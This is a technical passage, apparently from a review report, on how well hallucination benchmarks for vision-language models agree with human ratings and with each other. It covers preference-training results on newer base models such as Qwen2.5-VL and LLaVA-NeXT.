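Recall on COCO can also overstate what a description has lost, because COCO labels only 80 types of object. In an example from the CHAIR-DPO paper, the base model describes a woman painting a wall and hallucinates two other people and a chair. The trained model omits these, along with a couch that the paper doesn't mark as an error, and adds that the woman is wearing glasses. COCO has a class for couches but none for eyeglasses, so recall falls despite the correct new detail. AMBER has a wider vocabulary, and recall drops less on it for all four trained models. In relative terms, RLAIF-V's recall on COCO is 15% lower than the base model's, while its Cover on AMBER is only 3% lower.

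Lee's results come from one base model, one prompt and greedy decoding, and both COCO sets come from the same collection. The results cover only objects, so they would not show whether a model became better at colours, numbers or spatial relations.

The results can't show how often preference training lowers recall, because the four models in the comparison had all lost recall already. The study left POVID out of the main comparison because POVID doesn't name fewer objects than the base model, and its CHAIRi on COCO was only 0.7 points lower. On AMBER, POVID's hallucination rate was 9.8%, worse than the base model's 7.5%. The study also left out OPA-DPO, for technical reasons.

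## Automatic scores checked against human ratings: judge models and fixed rules

Comparing benchmarks shows that they disagree, but not which of them scores answers correctly. In *Evaluating the Quality of Hallucination Benchmarks for Large Vision-Language Models*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked several benchmarks by repeating each test, rewording its prompts and having a person review the answers. They used 20 checkpoints from nine families of open models, including LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. None of the checkpoints had been trained on AI feedback to reduce hallucination. The paper's February 2026 revision is titled *Measuring the Measurers*.

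### Four measures of a benchmark's quality

Three of the measures are Pearson correlations between two lists of scores for the same models:

$$r(S, S') = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, S')}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_{S'}}$$

S is the list of original scores, Cov is the covariance, and σ is the standard deviation. Only the second list changes between measures. The revision adds a fourth measure, which is a simple proportion.

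- agreement on repetition = r(S, S_retest), where S_retest comes from a second run with a different random seed
- agreement after rewording = r(S, S_reworded), where S_reworded comes from the same test with rewritten prompts
- criterion validity = r(S, S_human), where S_human comes from a person who read the models' answers to 100 random items and decided whether each answer contained a hallucination
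- share of valid items = valid items ÷ all items checked

An item is invalid if its question is ambiguous or its reference answer is wrong. About 85% of POPE's 9,000 questions are valid, based on Neuhaus and Hein's counts for RePOPE.

The table gives the three correlations from the 2024 version. OpenCHAIR extends CHAIR to an open vocabulary, and GAVIE uses a GPT model to grade answers for accuracy and relevance. HQH is Yan and colleagues' own benchmark.

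| Benchmark | Task | Score | Repetition | Rewording | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | yes/no | accuracy | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER-d | yes/no | accuracy | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER-g | description | CHAIR | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | description | open-vocabulary CHAIR | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | open question | judge's grade | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| GAVIE | open question | judge's grade | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
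| HQH | open question | judge's verdict | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The yes/no tests agree best with the human review among the older benchmarks, but rewording changes their results most. The two judge-graded tests show the opposite pattern. *Measuring the Measurers* reports better results for MMHal-Bench, with 0.88 after rewording and 0.75 against the human review. It also reports 0.96 for HQH against the human review. The human-review figures for POPE, AMBER-g and OpenCHAIR are the same in both versions.

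### Reversed yes/no questions

Yan and colleagues rephrased each POPE question in the negative, as they did for AMBER-d. A model that interprets the negation correctly should give the opposite answer and keep its accuracy. The table shows the POPE results for five checkpoints, in per cent.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Yes-ratio | Accuracy, reversed | Yes-ratio, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82.7 | 43.9 | 80.2 | 58.1 |
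| InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XL | 82.1 | 43.9 | 81.2 | 59.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.5 | 47.8 | 56.9 | 43.9 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B | 83.3 | 46.0 | 49.9 | 1.2 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 83.1 | 47.9 | 36.8 | 49.9 |

(The paper's own table of these results seems to have the labels for POPE and AMBER-d swapped. The scores above come from a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, as POPE has, and they reproduce POPE's coefficient of 0.36.)

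Yan and colleagues blame response bias, a tendency to say "yes" or "no" whatever the question. That explanation fits InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B well, because the model answered "no" to almost every reversed question, which gives about 50% accuracy on a balanced test.

It doesn't fit InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B, which answered "yes" half the time and still scored 36.8%, far worse than guessing, probably because it often overlooked the negation and answered the original question. If it had always done so, its accuracy would have been about 17%. Four other checkpoints also scored below 41% on the reversed questions.

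POPE's 0.36 partly measures how well models handle negation, which has little to do with hallucination. The POPE test was also much harsher than the one for MMHal-Bench, in which Yan and colleagues replaced the questions with synonymous ones. The gap between 0.36 and 0.84 therefore doesn't show that merely rephrasing POPE's questions would change its ranking that much.

Still, the result matters for anyone who uses LLaVA-1.5-7B as a base model. LLaVA-1.5-13B scores only 1.2 points higher than the 7B model on the original questions but 23 points higher on the reversed ones, a difference that POPE accuracy alone doesn't show.

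### A reworded request for a description

For AMBER-g the change was much smaller. "Describe the image." became "Provide a description of the image." Some models responded by writing far less:

| Checkpoint | Words | CHAIR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL | 105 → 10 | 15.1 → 3.7 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B | 107 → 11 | 19.0 → 3.3 |
| InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B | 56 → 23 | 10.9 → 4.4 |
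| Otter | 47 → 63 | 10.2 → 12.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75 → 71 | 7.5 → 7.5 |

InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B went from last to third among 18 checkpoints, though nothing about the model had changed.

Most of the instability comes from the InstructBLIP family. Excluding its four checkpoints raises the correlation between results under the two prompts from 0.53 to 0.87, as calculated for this report from the published scores. The new wording barely affected LLaVA-1.5-7B, so prompt wording is probably a smaller problem in comparisons among models trained from it. But the study's results don't rule out the possibility that preference training could change how a model responds to a prompt.

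### What each scorer misses

The human reviewer counted any false statement in an answer, but most of the automatic scores cover a narrower set of errors. On POPE, a model that was asked whether an image contained a backpack said yes and added that the backpack was on the ground next to a truck. A woman was wearing the backpack and there was no truck, but POPE checks only the "yes". On AMBER-d, a model correctly denied that a mountain was blue, then called it white when it was green. On AMBER-g, a description of a football match got a perfect CHAIR score even though it mentioned several other players and the picture showed only two people.

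Such cases are rare enough on POPE that the correlation is still 0.96. They should be more common in descriptions, where colours, numbers and positions make up much of the text. Yan and colleagues attribute the lower figures for AMBER-g and OpenCHAIR to this, since both metrics check only whether objects exist.

Judge grades go wrong for a different reason. MMHal-Bench's 0-to-6 grades combine informativeness with hallucination. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reproduces the instructions: a very informative answer with no hallucination gets 5, and a somewhat informative one with no hallucination gets 4. Two answers without hallucinations can therefore get different grades, depending on how informative the judge considers them. Yan and colleagues think current language models can't make this distinction consistently. In one of their examples, a model was asked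 whether an iPod touch or an iPod nano was larger. It answered that the iPod was larger than the iPhone, and the judge gave it 5 although the picture contained no iPhone.

Yan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge in the 2024 version to save money. It scored very generously, giving LLaVA-1.5-7B an average of 3.82 on MMHal-Bench, while the papers that tested the same model with GPT-4 or GPT-4V as the judge reported between 1.86 and 2.42. The agreement of 0.45 with the human review therefore reflects MMHal-Bench with a weak judge more than the benchmark as its designers used it. A better judge may also be why the agreement rose to 0.75 in the revision.

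The human review has weaknesses too. According to an appendix, a single expert spent about three hours on each benchmark. If that covers 100 items for each of 20 checkpoints, the expert spent about five seconds on each answer. That is enough to check a yes/no answer but hardly enough to read a 75-word description, let alone check it against the image. Mistakes in the human labels may therefore explain some of the description benchmarks' shortfall.

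### How HQH asks for a factual check

HQH keeps open questions but gives the judge an easier task. Its images come from the validation set of Visual Genome, a collection in which people annotated objects, attributes and relations in detail. Yan and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. Rules for each of eight error types turn the annotations into questions with reference answers.
2. People review every question and remove bad ones. They dropped "What is the man doing?" for a picture with two men, and a question about a sticker whose reference answer was "ASAP" when the sticker read "ASCAP".
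3. The remaining 4,000 questions form the benchmark. (An earlier release had 1,600.)

The judge doesn't see the image. It receives the question, the reference answer, a caption, the annotations with their positions and the model's answer. It then decides only whether the answer contains a hallucination, and gives brief evidence. The benchmark's score is the share of answers with one:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{answers judged to contain a hallucination}}{\text{all answers}}$$

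In one example, the question is what the horses are doing, and the reference answer is "Walking". The model answers that the horses are wearing blankets and standing in a field, with a tree in the background and some buildings in the distance. GPT-3.5 finds a hallucination because nothing in the annotations supports the mention of buildings.

This reasoning would also penalize a true detail that the annotators left out. The prompt includes a warning that the information may be incomplete, but the judge cannot check the image. The revised version narrows the task further by having the judge compare the main part of an answer with the reference.

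Asking the judge for a verdict instead of a grade seems to work. With GPT-3.5 as the judge for all three benchmarks, agreement with the human review is 0.93 for HQH, 0.45 for MMHal-Bench and 0.31 for GAVIE. The switch to a verdict may not explain the whole gap, because HQH also has different images, cleaner reference answers, far more annotation for the judge to use and about 40 times as many questions as MMHal-Bench. Having the same judge give both a grade and a verdict on the same answers would separate the effect of the switch from these other differences. Yan and colleagues also designed HQH to do well on the measures in their framework, so its high scores on those measures are less surprising than they would be for an older benchmark.

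### What POPE's agreement of 0.96 means

The human reviewer read the answers that models gave to POPE's questions, so the 0.96 shows that the reviewer and POPE's scoring rule agree about those answers. Nobody compared POPE scores with the human labels for descriptions, so the 0.96 doesn't show whether POPE predicts errors in descriptions.

The published scores allow a rough test of that prediction. Seventeen of the checkpoints have both a POPE accuracy and a CHAIR score on AMBER-g. The rank correlation between the two is 0.08, although each benchmark agrees well with human review of its own answers. InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B ranks first of the 17 on POPE and last on AMBER-g.

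Description length causes part of this. Four checkpoints (three versions of BLIP2, and Qwen-VL) described images in about ten words, which kept their CHAIR scores low regardless of how accurately they recognized what was in the images. Without these four, the rank correlation is 0.45.

POPE predicts HQH's hallucination rate better than MMHal-Bench or AMBER-g does. Its rank correlation with that rate is 0.77 across 19 checkpoints, compared with 0.59 for MMHal-Bench's grades and 0.17 for AMBER-g's CHAIR, which is available for only 17 of them. Like POPE's questions, HQH's usually ask about one particular thing, and this may matter more than whether answers are yes/no or free-form. CHAIR can be badly misleading without a measure of length or recall. BLIP2-OPT-3B has the third-lowest CHAIR of the 17 checkpoints but hallucinated in 75% of its HQH answers, more than any other model.

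These checkpoints also differ widely in quality, which makes high correlations easy to get. POPE accuracy ranges from 55% to 83%, and Pearson's coefficient gives most weight to the models at the extremes. Nine checkpoints near the top are within 2.5 points of each other, and among them the rank correlation between POPE and HQH falls to 0.45. The human review can't confirm the order of those nine, because with 100 reviewed items each human score has a margin of error of about 7 points.

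This also explains how POPE can score 0.96 here even though its ranking was unrelated to RePOPE's. The models Neuhaus and Hein tested had similar scores, so wrong labels could change their order, but such labels don't matter much for separating LLaVA-1.5 from MiniGPT-4.

### Agreement for single answers and for whole models

CHAIR looks far worse when compared with human ratings one answer at a time. In *FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023), annotators split answers from LLaVA and InstructBLIP into small factual claims and checked each against the image. Answers scored from 1 (every claim wrong) to 5 (every claim right). CHAIR's Pearson correlation with these ratings was only 0.17, compared with the 0.88 that Yan and colleagues found for AMBER-g.

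The two figures are compatible. A single description may contain only one or two objects that CHAIR can count, along with several wrong colours or positions that it does not measure. Averaging over a thousand images removes much of that noise, so CHAIR can rank models tolerably well even though it is nearly useless for judging one answer.

Jing and colleagues' metric, FaithScore, imitates the annotators' procedure. ChatGPT picks out the parts of an answer that describe the image, leaving out opinions and inferences, and splits them into single claims. A vision model then checks each claim, and the score is the share of claims it accepts. The score's correlation with human ratings was 0.48, nearly three times CHAIR's. The vision models were the weak point, since even the best of them, LLaVA-1.5, judged only about 85% of the claims correctly.

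RLAIF-V labels its training data with much the same procedure as FaithScore, so the procedure's accuracy matters for AI feedback as well as for testing. In *Painting with Words* (2025), human ratings of detailed captions had a correlation of 0.19 with FaithScore, 0.35 with RLAIF-V's check and 0.66 with the paper's own metric. The paper gives completeness and accuracy equal importance, so the two low figures may partly reflect omissions, which neither older method penalizes. They are compatible with the finding that people agreed with 96.7% of RLAIF-V's training pairs, because ordering two answers to one prompt is easier than scoring captions of many different images.

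Automatic scores seem to agree better with human ratings when the checker has more information. *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (2024) found that a metric using both the image and a reference caption agreed better with human ratings than FaithScore, which uses only the image, or FactScore, which uses only the reference.

The oldest of these comparisons, by Rohrbach and colleagues, measured something slightly different from the others: which of five captions people preferred for each of 500 images. METEOR, a measure of overlap with human-written captions, correlated with these preferences at 0.27, and adding CHAIR raised the correlation to 0.30. People evidently cared about hallucinated objects, but also about many other things.

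### Different scorers on the same answers

Recent judge models agree closely with people when they only classify whether an answer contains a hallucination. In *HALP* (2026), GPT-4 matched the consensus of three annotators on 97% of 200 answers. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) compared several judges on questions about satellite and aerial images. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-max each agreed with the other judges' combined verdict more than 90% of the time, with a kappa above 0.80 (kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance).

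High agreement on single answers doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. *CapArena* (2025) assesses the two separately because a metric can agree with people on most captions and still favour certain models. If a judge makes six mistakes in 200 answers, 100 from each of two models, the mistakes hardly matter when they are spread evenly. But if all six miss hallucinations in one model's answers, that model gains 6 points, which is more than the gap between OPA-DPO and RLAIF-V on AMBER-g.

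*PVFH-Bench* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to regrade every answer from ten models, with the same criteria as the original judge, Qwen3.5-Flash. Qwen3.5-Plus stayed in first place and lost only 0.78 points, so the original judge had not simply favoured a model from its own family. But Seed-2.0-Lite lost 4.55 points. It often answered that the object in the question was absent, then gave the position of a substitute or said where the missing object would have been. GPT-5.4-mini graded such answers more strictly. The disagreement between the judges therefore came largely from one model's way of answering, which is the kind of behaviour that preference training changes.

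Fixed rules can also favour some models. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) rescored answers from five open models, varying only what the scoring code does when it can't find a clear choice. POPE's code counts such an answer as "yes". Changing that rule moved accuracy by about one point, because models nearly always answer POPE's questions clearly.

On MMAD, a test about defects in industrial parts, the official code picks the option whose spelling is closest to whatever the model wrote. This rule gave Pixtral-12B 65.6%, while counting unclear answers as wrong gave it 44.4%. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision gained 22 points from the rule, and the other three models gained nothing because they always named an option. In a sample of 110 unclear answers, human readers found that the model had chosen an option in only 23%, but the code marked 72% as correct. A language model judge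 interpreted the answers much more accurately than the rule, agreeing with the human label on 127 of 130 (the same 110 plus 20 clear ones).

None of these agreement figures is specific to models trained on AI feedback to hallucinate less, and such training could affect a judge's accuracy. A trained model may write more cautious or less detailed answers than its base model, and a judge that rewards detail will score the two differently. POVID's results give some reason for concern, since its improvement on MMHal-Bench almost vanished in a later test whose judge was also given the image. But MMHal-Bench's grades and the rule-based scores ranked the seven models in the OPA-DPO retest almost identically, which would be unlikely if judge errors were large compared with the gains from training. For preference-trained models, the RLAIF-V paper's human labels on 146 answers per model are a more direct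 check than any of the correlations above.

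## Whether the disagreement persists in newer base models

Most of the evidence on preference-trained models comes from LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023. Several papers from 2026 apply similar training to newer base models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the benchmarks mostly agree, though the gains are small. On other newer base models, some trained models still improve on one benchmark and get worse on another, sometimes by several points.

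### Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-8B

In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained three base models with OPPO, which adds a term to DPO. The term uses three versions of each image: one that magnifies the regions the model attends to, the original, and a noisy copy. It trains the model to make a correct answer more likely when the visual evidence is clearer. Some of the 8,000 training examples come from RLAIF-V's data.

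The comparison includes ordinary DPO and two variants, mDPO and CHiP. mDPO also trains the model to assign an answer a higher probability with the real image than with a damaged one, and CHiP adds comparisons of smaller parts of an answer. The table gives the results for the two newer base models as percentages. Higher is better for Cover and the POPE columns, and lower is better for the other three columns, which are hallucination rates.

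| Model | AMBER-g Hal | AMBER-g Cover | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench | POPE accuracy | POPE precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.1 | 54.6 | 40.7 | 27.5 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| + DPO | 20.5 | 54.9 | 38.5 | 27.0 | 86.8 | 86.2 |
| + mDPO | 20.8 | 54.7 | 39.2 | 27.2 | 86.6 | 85.9 |
| + CHiP | 20.3 | 54.8 | 37.2 | 26.5 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| + OPPO | 19.2 | 55.8 | 35.8 | 25.4 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
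| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 49.7 | 61.1 | 11.3 | 40.6 | 85.5 | 90.3 |
| + DPO | 38.3 | 61.2 | 9.0 | 45.8 | 85.2 | 84.3 |
| + mDPO | 28.6 | 57.9 | 8.7 | 40.6 | 87.8 | 82.0 |
| + CHiP | 27.2 | 57.6 | 5.4 | 39.6 | 88.0 | 91.8 |
| + OPPO | 26.4 | 58.0 | 4.3 | 39.5 | 87.9 | 92.5 |

The benchmarks agree on Qwen2.5-VL. OPPO is best on every metric, and no method falls below the base model on any of them. The three hallucination rates and POPE precision rank the five models in the same order. CHiP drops from second to fourth on POPE accuracy, but only 0.3 points separate those places. Cover rises slightly, so the models aren't hallucinating less by naming fewer objects.

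The gaps are too small for most of this order to mean much. DPO improves on AMBER-g by about six descriptions out of 1,004. One answer on MMHal-Bench changes the result by a full point, so the base model, DPO and mDPO are within half an answer of each other. Even OPPO gains only about 19 descriptions on AMBER-g and two answers on MMHal-Bench.

On LLaVA-NeXT, the differences are larger and the benchmarks agree less. DPO lowers the AMBER-g hallucination rate by 11.4 points without lowering Cover, but it raises the MMHal-Bench rate by 5.2 points (five answers) and lowers POPE precision by 6 points. If the POPE figures come from the same questions, DPO nearly doubles the share of absent objects that the model marks as present, from 8.5% to 16.1%. RLAIF-V had the opposite effect on LLaVA-1.5, making the model more cautious both on POPE and in its descriptions. The other three methods reduce hallucination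 more than DPO on LLaVA-NeXT but also lower Cover by about three points.

The two object tests also disagree about the base models. LLaVA-NeXT hallucinates far less often than Qwen2.5-VL on Object HalBench (11.3% against 40.7%) but far more often on AMBER-g (49.7% against 21.1%). Both tests use free-form answers and check objects by rule, so neither answer format nor a judge can explain the disagreement.

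The paper's LLaVA-1.5 results are less reliable. Zou and colleagues state that they retested all the preference methods in one pipeline, but seven of their mDPO scores are identical to ones that Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) list in *DA-DPO* for reference only. DPO's POPE scores are also impossible on a balanced test. With a precision of 79.8%, even a model that confirmed every object present could reach only 87.3% accuracy, but the table has 87.6%. mDPO's POPE scores are the same on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, so at least one of those pairs is doubtful too.

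### Four visual reasoning models

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Matters*, used a method called RC-DPO to train four visual reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. Another model, Qwen3-VL, scores candidate chains of reasoning, and the highest-scoring chain becomes the preferred one. The rejected chain lacks the words that depended most on the image. In addition to ordinary DPO, RC-DPO trains the model to give the same correct answer a higher probability after the preferred chain than after the rejected one.

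Kong and colleagues also adapted RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO to the four models. The table gives each method's change from its base model in percentage points, with POPE accuracy averaged over the three settings. There are no AMBER results for OpenVLThinker.

| Base model and method | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench rate | AMBER-g Hal | AMBER-g Cover | POPE accuracy | AMBER-d accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
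| MM-Eureka, RLAIF-V | −0.7 | +3.1 | −3.2 | −3.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| MM-Eureka, OPA-DPO | −5.0 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −1.8 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| MM-Eureka, RC-DPO | −12.7 | −13.5 | −5.0 | −3.1 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| R1-Onevision, RLAIF-V | +1.3 | −6.2 | +1.2 | +0.7 | +2.7 | +2.2 |
| R1-Onevision, OPA-DPO | +3.3 | −3.1 | −2.8 | −0.8 | +7.7 | +7.1 |
| R1-Onevision, RC-DPO | −15.0 | −10.4 | −14.8 | −4.2 | +9.4 | +15.1 |
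| ThinkLite-VL, RLAIF-V | +2.3 | −8.3 | +3.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL, OPA-DPO | −0.4 | −13.5 | +6.9 | +3.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| ThinkLite-VL, RC-DPO | −12.0 | −25.0 | −3.1 | −1.5 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| OpenVLThinker, RLAIF-V | −4.4 | −2.1 | – | – | −1.2 | – |
| OpenVLThinker, OPA-DPO | −4.7 | +3.1 | – | – | +1.2 | – |
| OpenVLThinker, RC-DPO | −7.4 | −11.5 | – | – | +1.3 | – |

RC-DPO is the best method in every column except Cover, which it lowers on all three models with AMBER results. Kong and colleagues don't compare the models at equal recall, so some of the improvement may come from naming fewer objects. OPA-DPO is more accurate than RC-DPO on POPE's adversarial questions for two of the four models, by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

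With every base model, RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO each do worse than the base on at least one test. Many of these losses are within the margin of error, which is about five points on Object HalBench and three on AMBER-g. The clearest exception is OPA-DPO on ThinkLite-VL, which hallucinates in about 69 more AMBER-g descriptions than the base model but gives 13 fewer faulty answers on MMHal-Bench. Its descriptions also name more of the objects present, so greater detail may explain some of the increase in hallucinations.

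Kong and colleagues also tested two decoding methods, VCD and SID, so each base model has six versions. Across those six, the rankings by Object HalBench and by POPE accuracy have a correlation between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the base model. Much of that correlation comes from RC-DPO, which ranks first on both benchmarks. Without it, the correlation is between −0.2 and 0.3.

The free-form tests don't agree reliably on newer base models either. The correlation between Object HalBench and AMBER-g is 0.77 for R1-Onevision but only 0.26 for MM-Eureka and ThinkLite-VL, compared with 0.96 in the LLaVA-1.5 retest by Yang and colleagues. Three methods had very large gains in that retest, but only one does on the newer models, and the order of the others depends on much smaller differences.

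With reasoning models, the result can also depend on which part of the response a test scores. Kong and colleagues scored the reasoning and the final answer separately and found that the base models hallucinated much more in the reasoning. A yes/no test scores only the final answer, so it could miss an improvement in the reasoning that a test of the full response would detect.

### POPE gains that don't come from better vision

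The true-yes rate t and the false-yes rate f on POPE also follow from accuracy A and F1:

$$t = \frac{F1\,(1-A)}{1-F1}, \qquad f = t + 1 - 2A$$

R1-Onevision is scored as answering "yes" for 21.6% of absent objects on POPE's random questions and 22.2% on its adversarial ones. MM-Eureka's rates are 1.4% and 4.2%. If R1-Onevision were misreading images, it should do much better on the random questions. It may instead often fail to give a clear "yes" or "no", which POPE's code counts as "yes". After OPA-DPO, its rates are 2.6% and 7.5%, and the usual gap between the settings returns. The 7.7-point gain in accuracy could therefore come largely from clearer answers. Kong and colleagues don't report how many answers were unclear, so this remains a guess.

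RC-DPO barely changes ThinkLite-VL's adversarial accuracy on POPE, from 85.7% to 86.0%, but the model says yes more often. It confirms 84% of present objects instead of 78%, and 12.1% of absent ones instead of 6.2%. The model also hallucinates less in its free-form descriptions, which appears consistent with its slightly higher POPE accuracy but conflicts with its false-yes rate, which about doubled.

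RLAIF-V lowers POPE accuracy by 0.3 to 1.2 points on three of the reasoning models, compared with more than 3 points on LLaVA-1.5. Of those three, only OpenVLThinker also drops by several points on Object HalBench, and that drop is within the margin of error.

### Qwen2.5-VL-3B in two papers

*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* introduces UE-DPO, which puts more training weight on words in the preferred answer that the model seems to guess from language rather than from the image. Its Qwen2.5-VL-3B version was trained on about 5,700 human-feedback pairs from RLHF-V. The only three models to compare are the base, DPO and UE-DPO, which are too few for a rank correlation, and the paper doesn't report Cover.

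UE-DPO is best on all the free-form tests. It lowers the hallucination rate from 44.4% to 14.7% on AMBER-g, from 43.2% to 16.7% on Object HalBench and from 49% to 41% on MMHal-Bench. Ordinary DPO roughly halves the AMBER-g rate, to 22.6%, but raises the MMHal-Bench rate from 49% to 52%, a difference of about three answers.

The base model's AMBER-d scores are probably misprinted. The paper lists 90.0% accuracy and 86.0% F1, but those figures would mean that the model correctly answers "no" to only 31% of all questions. "No" is the right answer to 66%, so the model would get at least 35% wrong, which contradicts 90.0% accuracy. The two numbers are probably swapped. If so, UE-DPO lowers accuracy from 86.0% to 85.1% and F1 from 90.0% to 89.5%, a slight loss on yes/no questions alongside a very large improvement in descriptions, as with OPA-DPO on LLaVA-1.5. The paper attributes UE-DPO's lower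 accuracy to fewer "yes" answers.

In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same base and its 7B version on pairs of the model's own answers to enhanced and damaged copies of an image. Their tests mostly agree. On the 7B model, F1 on POPE rises from 86.9% to 88.2% and the AMBER-g rate falls from 29.0% to 24.9%. The only loss is 0.4 points of F1 on AMBER-d's attribute questions. On the 3B model, the AMBER-g rate falls by only 0.9 points, and AMBER-d F1 rises by 3.0 points on relations but falls by 0.5 on existence. This paper doesn't report Cover either.

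Both teams also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with ordinary DPO on RLHF-V's data. The AMBER-g rate fell by 21.8 points in the UE-DPO paper and rose by 0.4 points in Zhang and colleagues' results. The base model, training data and benchmark are nominally the same, so the difference probably comes from how each team trained or tested the model. It is larger than almost any disagreement between benchmarks within these papers.

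### A clear conflict on LLaVA-OneVision

Qiu and colleagues' results match the LLaVA-1.5 pattern most closely among those on a newer base model. Their method, DA-DPO, gives less weight to training pairs in which the better answer is easy to recognise. They used 180,000 pairs whose rejected answers came from weakened images or contained errors that a language model had inserted. The table shows the results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B in per cent.

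| Model | AMBER-g Hal | AMBER-g Cover | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench rate | POPE F1 | AMBER-d F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.4 | 74.8 | 41.3 | 37 | 87.2 | 90.6 |
| + DPO | 59.0 | 66.5 | 34.3 | 38 | 86.1 | 91.9 |
| + DA-DPO | 51.8 | 64.1 | 28.0 | 30 | 86.0 | 91.7 |

DA-DPO is best on all three free-form tests but worst on POPE, where it loses only 1.2 points. Cover falls by a substantial 10.7 points. POPE and AMBER-d also move in opposite directions, as they did for RLAIF-V on LLaVA-1.5, possibly again because the model answers "no" more often. Qiu and colleagues don't report yes-ratios that could confirm this.

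### Smaller gains and losses on other tests

Stronger base models hallucinate less to begin with, which may be one reason the benchmarks disagree less on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) applies one method to several base models and averages five hallucination measures from Object HalBench and AMBER-g. The average fell from 25.2 to 3.7 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 9.5 to 8.2 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If training changes a model this little, it is also less likely to greatly lower its score on a yes/no test.

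Limited room for improvement can't be the whole explanation, since the trained Qwen2.5-VL still scores more than twice as high on this average as the trained LLaVA-1.5. Training data from older, weaker models could make the gains smaller in some papers, but Nam and Jeong took their training answers from the model being trained. Part of LLaVA-1.5's large improvement may also come from naming fewer objects, and training may have less effect on how many objects Qwen2.5-VL names.

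POPE also has little room to separate the models, but for a different reason. Most of the trained models differ by only a few tenths of a point, and the errors that Neuhaus and Hein found in POPE's labels can easily outweigh differences that small. Accuracy is still far from 100% for both base models, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B starts only 1.4 points above LLaVA-1.5-7B in the results of Zou and colleagues.

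Training can also lower a model's score on tests of other abilities, such as reading text. Zou and colleagues used KIE-HVQA, a set of questions about details in blurred or partly covered documents such as identity cards and invoices. Accuracy fell from 43.5% for the base model to between 27.8% and 31.6% after training, depending on which of the four methods was used. On TextHalu-Bench, which covers text in ordinary scenes, all four methods improved accuracy slightly, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Zou and colleagues suspect that training made the model worse at following KIE-HVQA's long instructions. If so, the drop is weak evidence that its vision got worse, but someone using the model to read invoices would still get worse answers.
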